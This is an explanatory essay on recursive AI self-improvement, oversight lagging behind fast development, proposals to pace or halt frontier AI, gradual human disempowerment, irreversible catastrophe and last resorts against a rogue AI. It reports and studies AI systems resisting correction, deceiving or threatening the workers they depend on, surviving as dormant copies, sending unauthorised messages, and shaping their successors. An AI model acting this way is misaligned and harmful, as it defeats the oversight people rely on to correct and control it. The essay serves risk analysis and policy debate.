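In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses the term recursive self-improvement only for the end point, when an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic writes that this has not happened and is not inevitable. But the feedback loop can begin earlier, once AI does enough of the research to make the next system arrive sooner.

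In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the self-improvement loop into three stages: more capable AI does more research work, this work adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. The loop speeds up only if the gains at these stages outweigh the growing difficulty of making further progress.

Suppose each doubling of AI capability makes research twice as fast, but each doubling also takes 1.4 times as much research as the one before because the easiest ideas have already been used. Each doubling will then take 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the following ones take 8.4 months, 5.9 months, 4.1 months and so on. The whole series adds up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months.

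| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Five doublings | Ten doublings | The whole series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times | 33 months | 39 months | 40 months |
| 0.9 times | 49 months | 78 months | 120 months |
| The same | 60 months | 120 months | Never ends |
| 1.1 times | 73 months | 191 months | Never ends |

At a ratio of 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, growth slows, even though AI is still improving AI. No real process could fit endless doublings into 40 months, so the ratio would eventually have to rise, but ten doublings before then would multiply capability by about a thousand. Capability has no natural unit, so researchers have to infer the ratio from test scores and research output.

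### What could slow the loop

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample may over-represent researchers who already took the idea seriously.

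Computing power was the constraint interviewees mentioned most often, in 11 interviews. AI can propose thousands of experiments, but each one needs chips, and a company cannot build data centres as quickly as it can start more copies of a model. A shortage of good training data came up in five interviews.

Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. Suppose AI does 80% of the work in a research project ten times as fast, but the other 20%, such as waiting for a training run to finish, takes as long as before. The whole project would then be about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only five times as fast.

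Ideas can also become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a roughly steady rate for decades because the industry kept adding researchers. An AI workforce could grow much faster than a human one, but it would face the same rising difficulty.

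In 15 of the interviews, researchers distinguished running experiments from coming up with good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can produce any number of both.

### How much AI research AI can do

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to nearly seven working weeks.

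The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow.

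The models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI has measured its agents on its researchers' real work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

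A second report in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

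Naam (2026) uses these figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally with comparable models, and 41 times as long as those Google measured. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, though critics have replied that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job. It is a weaker reason to expect the loop to stall, because the success rate on OpenAI's own tasks doubled in seven months.

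### Whether AI progress has already sped up

Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. This is poor evidence of faster progress, because more code does not necessarily mean better models. METR looked for more direct evidence at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data and about fifteen staff interviews.

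In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

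AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers.

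OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, from tests of how well 13 models trained since GPT-3.5 predicted the company's own code after pretraining and before any further training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The result covers one company's models and one set of code, and it does not establish that AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily.

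AI could speed up research without causing progress to keep accelerating. Suppose AI made research twice as fast and then had no further effect. In the earlier example, each later doubling would take half as long as it would have without AI, but still 1.4 times as long as the one before, so progress would slow again. Davidson therefore takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until AI far exceeds human abilities.

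He thinks a doubling of speed without extra growth in computing power refutes the most pessimistic view of bottlenecks, but shortages could still slow progress later. In his view it "could go either way". Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is already more than people could handle.

### Why a faster loop leaves less time for oversight

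Someone has to test each new model, interpret the results and fix any problems before using it to build the next. If this takes three months, the first doubling in the example with a ratio of 0.7 leaves nine months to spare, but the fifth takes only 2.9 months in total. The company would then have to either wait for the tests or build on a model that had not been fully tested. If it waited, a competitor that did not would overtake it.

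Outside review already takes months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, assessed models that Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that the models' catastrophic risks had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. By the time the review came out, the models were nearly four months old and Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's staff took about eight weeks to shut down tests after first noticing unauthorised messages from their agents.

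Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers. The fear that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it came up in 17 of the interviews. Seventeen of the researchers expected companies and governments to increasingly reserve the AI systems best at research for internal use. If they are right, regulators and the public would learn about each generation of systems only after it had helped build the next.

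Faults could also pass from one generation of models to the next. A model that writes training code, produces training data and reviews test results has many chances to influence its successor. It could do this without planning to, for example by rewarding shortcuts it had learned itself. People would still approve every step, but they would increasingly rely on summaries written by the systems they were meant to check. Under the definition Chin and colleagues use, people would have lost control once they could no longer sense a problem in time to decide what to do about it.

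AI could also speed up oversight. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, and AI already helps people find faults in models. But overseers would need to know whether they could trust the AI helping them. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident faced this problem on a small scale when they had to use one of the models involved to read the transcripts. Automated oversight is also easiest where answers can be checked, but deciding whether a model has the right goals requires the kind of judgement on which AI has improved least.

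### Proposals to halt or slow self-improvement

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, responded on 24 September 2026 to that week's speeches about AI at the United Nations. In the response, *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the institute's president asked every country to halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He also asked for licences that would require companies to guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems are safe and controllable. Under his proposal, companies would be liable for harm, executives could face criminal charges, and countries would close their markets to firms that failed to meet basic safety requirements.

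Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow progress without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for having changed his mind about speed: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because of its growing ability to build the next generation, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He proposed three steps:

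- Frontier companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they could verify safety commitments and examine how companies train their models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
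- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn from models that misbehave. He dismisses earlier calls for a pause because he thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

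In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included a speed limit among five principles for legislation. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later ones. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

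Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offered 14 days wholly inadequate. He compares AI companies to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who needs to stop rather than slow down a little. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the point of greatest danger. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time that Amodei himself thinks would make a large difference.

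All of these totals are upper limits, since researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. The statutory version could provide useful extra time, while the voluntary version would mostly test whether a waiting period is workable. Aguirre's halt would provide far more time if governments could define and enforce it. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split over whether such red lines were a good idea.

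### How people could lose influence gradually

Human control could weaken even if governments prevent runaway self-improvement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI can do people's work better and more cheaply, the need disappears and deliberate steering becomes less effective.

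People have economic influence mainly because they earn and spend money. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and that consumer spending accounts for about 70%. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to others, but AI could take over almost all mental work, including the tasks people would otherwise move to. A company that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose business to faster rivals, so even reluctant managers would have to stop insisting on it.

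People might not feel poor while this happened. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays out 60 in wages. If output grows tenfold and the wage share falls to 8%, total wages rise to 80. Workers are a third better off, but through their earnings they now direct only 8% of the economy, down from 60%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If output grows only fivefold and the wage share still falls to 8%, total wages fall to 40. In the extreme case, which they call absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford necessities because businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy.

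The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas, so an idea could spread because machines reproduce it easily, even if it harms people.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People wrote about it so much that it entered the training data for later models, and models from other companies could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting. It did little harm. This part of the argument is the hardest to test because there is no agreed measure of whether a culture serves the people in it.

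States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that wants a productive workforce has to provide schools, and a ruler who wants obedient troops cannot mistreat their families too badly. If most revenue came from taxing AI companies, and AI did the policing and administration, a government would lose little by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to the public. The same loss of dependence would help someone plan a coup, but it could make a government less responsive even if no one planned it.

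They also expect that attempts to protect people in one area will weaken people's position in another. For example, a state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income to replace lost wages. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, but the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

### Ownership, voting and slow adoption

One objection is that people would still own the companies, land and machines. If AI made shareholders rich, they would keep spending, and the economy would keep serving them. Most people own too little for this to help them, though a government could give everyone shares. Ownership also lasts only as long as the state enforces it. Kulveit and colleagues cite AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrialists despite starting with most of the wealth. But many aristocrats stayed comfortable for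 generations as their influence declined, so the example fits relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment.

Democracy poses a more serious problem for the argument, because people don't have to work to vote. Pensioners contribute little labour, yet governments in many countries spend heavily on them and fear losing their support. Norway stayed democratic as it grew rich on oil, and the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo concluded in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals does not generally promote dictatorship. People therefore do not always lose political power when the state no longer needs their taxes.

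In reply, Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones, and voters might use it to form their opinions. Strikes would lose their force, and police could use AI surveillance to stop protests early. Pensioners and Norwegians also live in societies that still need human workers, soldiers and officials. Their experience is evidence that democratic institutions can survive when citizens lose some of their economic leverage, but no society has yet tested what happens when they lose all of it.

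Slow adoption is another reason for doubt. Companies take years to reorganise around new technology, and OpenAI's own agents still fail at most inference coding. People can bargain as long as they are needed for essential work. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on speed. They argue that many small changes could have the same effect as one great advance. In a simplified economic model they present, wages rise at first because people are still needed for the remaining tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising pay during the transition would therefore be poor evidence that the danger had passed.

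*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) reasonably criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment could destroy the demand that pays for new data centres, and angry voters could restrict AI while they still had the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to discourage such restrictions, since countries that imposed them might fall behind. Yet countries have kept costly labour and safety laws for decades despite this pressure. Kulveit and colleagues show how people could lose influence and why the process might be hard to stop, but not that it would continue until people had no influence left.

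### A loss of control with no alarm

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of influence as a risk with no single agent causing it and no single defining event. Every AI system involved could be doing what its owner asked.

Suppose that people make all of a society's important decisions today, and that each year their share falls by 5% of what it was the year before. After 30 years, people would make about 21% of those decisions. The largest fall would come in the first year, when people would still make 95% of the decisions and have the least reason to worry. The yearly falls would then get smaller, so people watching for a sudden drop would not see one.

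Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the process instead. Governments could track AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much of the most popular culture is still created by people, and whether legislation is becoming too complex for people to follow. They could respond by requiring human decisions in some areas, limiting what AI systems may own, or taxing AI revenue to support human work.

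Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They also do not know what level of human influence would be critically low, so a government tracking all these figures would still have to guess when to act.

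## Why the harm might be impossible to undo

A government that acts too late can usually repair some of the damage, but advocates of red lines think it could repair very little after some AI catastrophes. This is a large part of why they want prohibitions in advance instead of penalties afterwards. They give several reasons why the damage might be permanent, and a reason that applies to a pandemic may not apply to a coup.

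Irreversibility strengthens the case for a red line only when the harm is also very large. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Sunstein points out that every loss is permanent in one sense, since someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. He suggests asking what it would cost to reverse a harm, because people can restore a cleared forest at great expense but cannot bring back the dead. He adds that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but calls for no special precautions.

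### Existential catastrophe

Philosophers call the risk of the worst irreversible harms "existential risk". Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines it as a risk where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, which Bostrom calls extremely horrible, would not qualify because humanity could eventually recover from it. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* lists both extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as examples. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a dystopia with no way out.

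Bostrom and Ord treat the loss of the future as a different kind of harm from a large death toll. Derek Parfit made the best-known argument for this in 1984. He thought the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. With 8 billion people alive, the second war would kill 80 million more people than the first. But if humanity would otherwise have lasted another 500,000 years, with 100 million births a year, extinction would also prevent 50 trillion births.

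Some philosophers deny that failing to create people harms anyone, so they would count the 80 million deaths but not the 50 trillion missing lives. They still have ample reason to prevent extinction, since it would kill everyone alive. The disagreement matters most when a precaution would heavily burden living people and reduce the risk only slightly.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds that the concept is not completely clear and discusses whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. If a global dictatorship had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever falling, a good future would still be possible, so humanity would arguably have kept its potential, but the expected value of the future would have dropped to almost nothing. Expected value is the more useful measure for policy, because nobody could prove that a regime would never fall.

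Six features of AI catastrophes could make the harm permanent.

| Reason | Where it applies | What recovery would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is left | Engineered pandemics; an AI system that tries to kill everyone | Isolated survivors |
| The harm copies itself | Contagious pathogens; AI agents that replicate | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
| Nobody can recall the knowledge or the model | Biological, chemical and cyber misuse | Defences that make it less useful |
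| A capable system opposes correction | Loss of control to a misaligned system | Human control of power, chips and networks |
| A regime can prevent its own replacement | AI-enabled coups; mass surveillance | Foreign rivals, defections or a disputed succession |
| Society cannot run without the system | Gradual loss of influence | Time, and people who can still do the work |

Nerve gas, a long blackout or a swarm of armed drones could kill a great many people, but the survivors could rebuild. Even a nuclear war that killed five billion people would leave about three billion. For these attacks, the case for a red line has to depend mainly on the number of deaths.

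### Extinction

RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of AI and human extinction in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to refute it by working out how an AI system might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone, without considering whether it would have a motive to do so.

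Even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in existence, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. A single pathogen would probably not cause human extinction either. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

However, the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100% lethal. The AI system would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. It could also make the planet uninhabitable by secretly arranging the large-scale production of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide.

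An AI system would need four capabilities to cause human extinction, according to Vermeer's article. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

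The study is good evidence that killing everyone would be very hard, even for a capable system. But it covers only three known dangers and cannot rule out a method nobody has thought of. It also excludes the collapse of civilisation, which might be permanent too. If 800,000 survivors increased by 1% a year, they would need about 930 years to reach today's population. Europe's population recovered within roughly two centuries of the Black Death, but Europe had kept its farms, towns and written records.

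### Harm that copies itself

An AI agent that can copy itself might keep spreading, as a contagious pathogen does, whereas the damage from an explosion stops growing within seconds. To stop the agent, responders would have to remove copies faster than new ones appeared, and then find the last few.

People have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. The campaign had an effective vaccine, and the virus infected only humans and left visible marks on them. Diseases that also infect animals, or that spread before symptoms appear, are much harder to eliminate.

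Mirror bacteria would be the extreme case. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be built from molecules of the opposite handedness to those in nature. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognise such bacteria, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. If the bacteria became established in soil or water, there would be no realistic way to remove them.

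The scientists thought that making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would require large investments, but AI that speeds up biological research could shorten that time. They recommended that nobody create mirror life without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Some of them had worked towards creating it, which makes their warning more credible. Sceptics reply that mirror bacteria would find little in nature to feed on, but fully testing this would require making the bacteria, which could cause the harm the scientists warned about.

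Computer programs can also be hard to eliminate. Conficker, a worm that began spreading in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of machines a decade later, long after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used, though it did little harm by then. A capable AI agent would be harder to hide because it needs far more computing power than a worm, but a few surviving copies could do more harm if they were able to adapt.

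### Models and knowledge that nobody can recall

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had put the weights online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. If 10,000 people download a model and 99.9% of them later delete it, ten people still have copies, and any of them can share it again.

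The ability to use an AI model is less likely to be lost than the ability to build a nuclear weapon, because the model's weights are a complete record and running them takes ordinary computing skills. In the 2000s, American engineers struggled for years to reproduce Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, because the people who had made it had left and the records were incomplete. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that if people stopped designing nuclear weapons, enough tacit knowledge could disappear to partly "uninvent" them.

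Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, but the resulting harm does not have to be permanent. Defenders can fix the software flaws that the model can find, which makes it less useful to hackers. Governments can restrict access to pathogens and laboratory equipment. Protection against an engineered disease takes longer, because somebody has to develop and manufacture vaccines and persuade people to take them. Publishing weights is therefore more dangerous where defences improve slowly, and they improve more slowly in biology than in software.

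### A system that opposes correction

Unlike a power station under repair, a capable misaligned AI system might resist attempts to stop it, and it could learn from each attempt and prepare for the next.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a 2026 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher, treats stopping the damage and removing the threat as separate tasks, because cutting network connections might contain a system without destroying it. If dormant copies survived on other machines, they could resume when people restored the connections, and the system would have learned from its failed attempt. Leaving the networks off indefinitely would prevent this but would itself cause enormous harm.

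AI systems still depend on people, which makes loss of control easier to reverse. They need electricity, chips and working networks, and people maintain all three. A system that killed its maintenance workers today would soon stop running. This dependence protects people from extermination better than from domination, because a system could pay, deceive or threaten the workers it needed. The protection would weaken if robots could run power stations and chip factories without human help.

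### Lock-in

Dictatorships have ended in several ways. Allied armies defeated Nazi Germany. Spain adopted a democratic constitution three years after Francisco Franco died, and Romania's communist government fell in 1989 after the army changed sides. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian regimes were vulnerable mainly because new leaders often wanted reform and people could see that life was better in freer countries.

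AI could remove some of these weaknesses. A ruler whose police and army were machines would not have to fear them changing sides. The ruler could also instruct AI systems to continue the same policies after the ruler's death, which might prevent a reformer from taking over. Foreign armies would still be a threat unless the regime ruled the world or had a decisive military lead.

Small differences in a regime's yearly chance of falling have large effects over centuries. The figures below assume that the chance never changes.

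| Yearly chance that the regime falls | Chance that it lasts 100 years | Chance that it lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | About 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AI as capable as humans could make lock-in last for millions of years. Digital systems could store an exact record of a regime's aims, correct copying errors and enforce those aims without tiring or dying. They assume that most of the world's economic and military power supports the arrangement when it begins. Such lock-in would also require systems that reliably do what the regime wants for that long, which developers cannot yet guarantee even for a few hours.

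A coup in one country is much easier to imagine than permanent world government, but it is easier to reverse. Rival states could support the opposition or defeat the regime in a war. A national dictatorship would usually count as endurable under Bostrom's definition, even if people spent their whole lives under it. It could become an existential risk if the country had a large enough lead in AI to subdue the others.

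### Dependence

People can also lose the ability to do without an AI system even if it never resists them. Ukrainian engineers could restore power by hand in 2015 because the manual controls still existed and they knew how to use them. Gruetzemacher's paper calls the opposite outcome "slow capture", in which people depend on AI for years while their skills and their oversight of it decline.

A society in this position could not safely turn the system off all at once. Training a grid operator takes months or years, but hospitals and shops would run out of supplies in days or weeks. People could still take the work back gradually if the system kept operating in the meantime. Japan did something comparable after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Nuclear plants had supplied nearly 30% of its electricity, and within 14 months all of them were offline. The country made up the shortfall by burning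 imported fuel in older power stations and using less electricity.

Japan had spare power stations and could buy fuel for them. A society that had closed its manual control rooms and stopped training people to run them would have no such reserve, and companies have little incentive to pay for one. Dependence alone is still the easiest of the six reasons to overcome, because the cost of reversing it can be spread over years. It becomes much more serious if the AI system also resists being replaced, or if the people who profit from it can block the change.

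### Why irreversibility favours waiting

Irreversibility can change a decision even when nobody knows whether the harm will happen. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it, when the costs and benefits were uncertain. The authorities could preserve the forest and still allow logging later, but if they allowed logging now, they would lose the chance to preserve it. As Sunstein recounts, Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

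Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. He showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Economists now call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". Fisher later set out three conditions for it: people are uncertain about future costs and benefits, they can expect to learn more with time, and at least one alternative is irreversible.

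The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to deploy an AI system. Suppose the system has an 8% chance of being unsafe, and the company gains 10 by deploying it if it is safe but loses 100 if it is not. If the company waits, it loses 2 but learns whether the system is safe, and can then deploy it or abandon it accordingly.

| Loss if the system is unsafe | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting |
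|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2 | 0.92 × 10 − 2 = 7.2 |
| 10, because people can undo most of the damage | 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 10 = 8.4 | 0.92 × 10 − 2 = 7.2 |

In the first row, deployment looks worthwhile because its average value, 1.2, is above zero. A company that deployed for that reason would make the mistake Henry described, because the average value of waiting is six times as high. In the second row, the company can recall the system and repair most of the damage, so deploying at once is better. With these numbers, waiting is better whenever the loss would exceed 25.

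Sunstein has built two legal principles on this reasoning, neither of which requires proof that the harm is likely. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should spend resources now to keep the option of preventing it later. He also argues for special precautions against the worst outcomes, partly because people underestimate how much a catastrophic loss adds to the expected harm.

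Sunstein also calls a loss irreversible when no payment could make up for it, because what is lost is different in kind from money. People who mourn an extinct species see its loss this way, and the same applies to the loss of self-government. A calculation like the one above leaves this out. Entering the loss of self-government as −100 makes it comparable with a company's profit, and someone could reasonably refuse to make that comparison.

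### Objections to waiting

Waiting is valuable only if people learn something from it. If the company in the example learned nothing from a delay, it would lose 2 and face the same choice afterwards. This is a serious problem for AI, because researchers may be unable to find out how a system behaves in the world until it is deployed. Amodei raised a similar objection to the 2023 calls for a pause.

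Waiting can be worthwhile even if it yields imperfect information. In the example, it would be worthwhile as long as tests during the delay detected more than a quarter of unsafe systems and never failed a safe one. A company can also learn by releasing a system to a few users under conditions that let it withdraw the system. This may teach the company more than laboratory tests would, but it would not work for a system whose weights have been published, or for one that behaves well until it has more power.

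Delay can also do permanent harm, because some patients will die if a treatment arrives a year later. Vermeer argues that people should not give up AI's benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year, so if a new AI system would prevent 1% of these deaths, a year's delay would result in 600,000 deaths. Even so, counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay would on average prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000.

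In 2003 Bostrom reached a far more extreme result by counting future people as well. He calculated that, on a utilitarian view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Both calculations are weak because nobody can measure how much a particular delay changes the risk of extinction. With stakes this large, an assumed reduction in risk too small to check could justify almost any delay.

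Delay might bring about one of the outcomes it is meant to prevent. If careful developers wait and careless ones do not, the careless ones may gain a lead that others cannot close, and a dictatorship with such a lead might entrench itself. Sunstein sees the same difficulty in environmental policy, where replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power exchanges one set of lasting risks for another. He writes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". An international agreement would reduce this problem for AI by making rivals wait too, but only if each could verify that the others were complying.

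Critics also object that people could have used this argument against any technology, including electricity and vaccines. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) makes a version of this criticism. He rejects the strong form of the principle, which demands regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. He argues that doing nothing also creates risks, so the principle would forbid every course of action if applied consistently.

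Fisher's three conditions partly answer this objection because they exclude technologies that people can withdraw at a tolerable cost. Electricity companies, for example, could take down a dangerous line. Advocates of waiting therefore need to explain how a particular AI system would cause permanent harm, not just say that the technology is new and powerful. They also need to say what they hope to learn and what result would end the wait.

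Biologists met that standard in the 1970s with a short pause that covered specific experiments and had an achievable purpose. In 1974, leading researchers called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February, and American guidelines in 1976 allowed most of the work to resume under containment. Regulators relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated.

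Proposals for AI are often less definite about when the wait would end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without risks such as extinction. People would keep access to current, safe applications, so they would lose much less by waiting. But no powerful technology is free of risk, so governments would need to agree on how much safety is enough to end the halt.

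### Last resorts against a rogue AI

The value of waiting depends on what people could do if something went wrong. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers the worst case, in which an AI system threatens humanity and has spread around the world or soon will. He looks only at measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

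| Option | Purpose | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth | The electromagnetic pulse would damage the electronics that AI runs on | Unpredictable effects on shielded equipment; severe damage to power supplies that people need; other nuclear states might retaliate |
| Shutting down the internet | Stop copies from spreading and coordinating | No central switch; many organisations abroad would have to cooperate; a capable system might find other routes; essential services would suffer |
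| Specialised AI | Compete with the rogue system for computing power, or find and delete it | Nobody has built it; if it were independent enough to win, people might lose control of it too |

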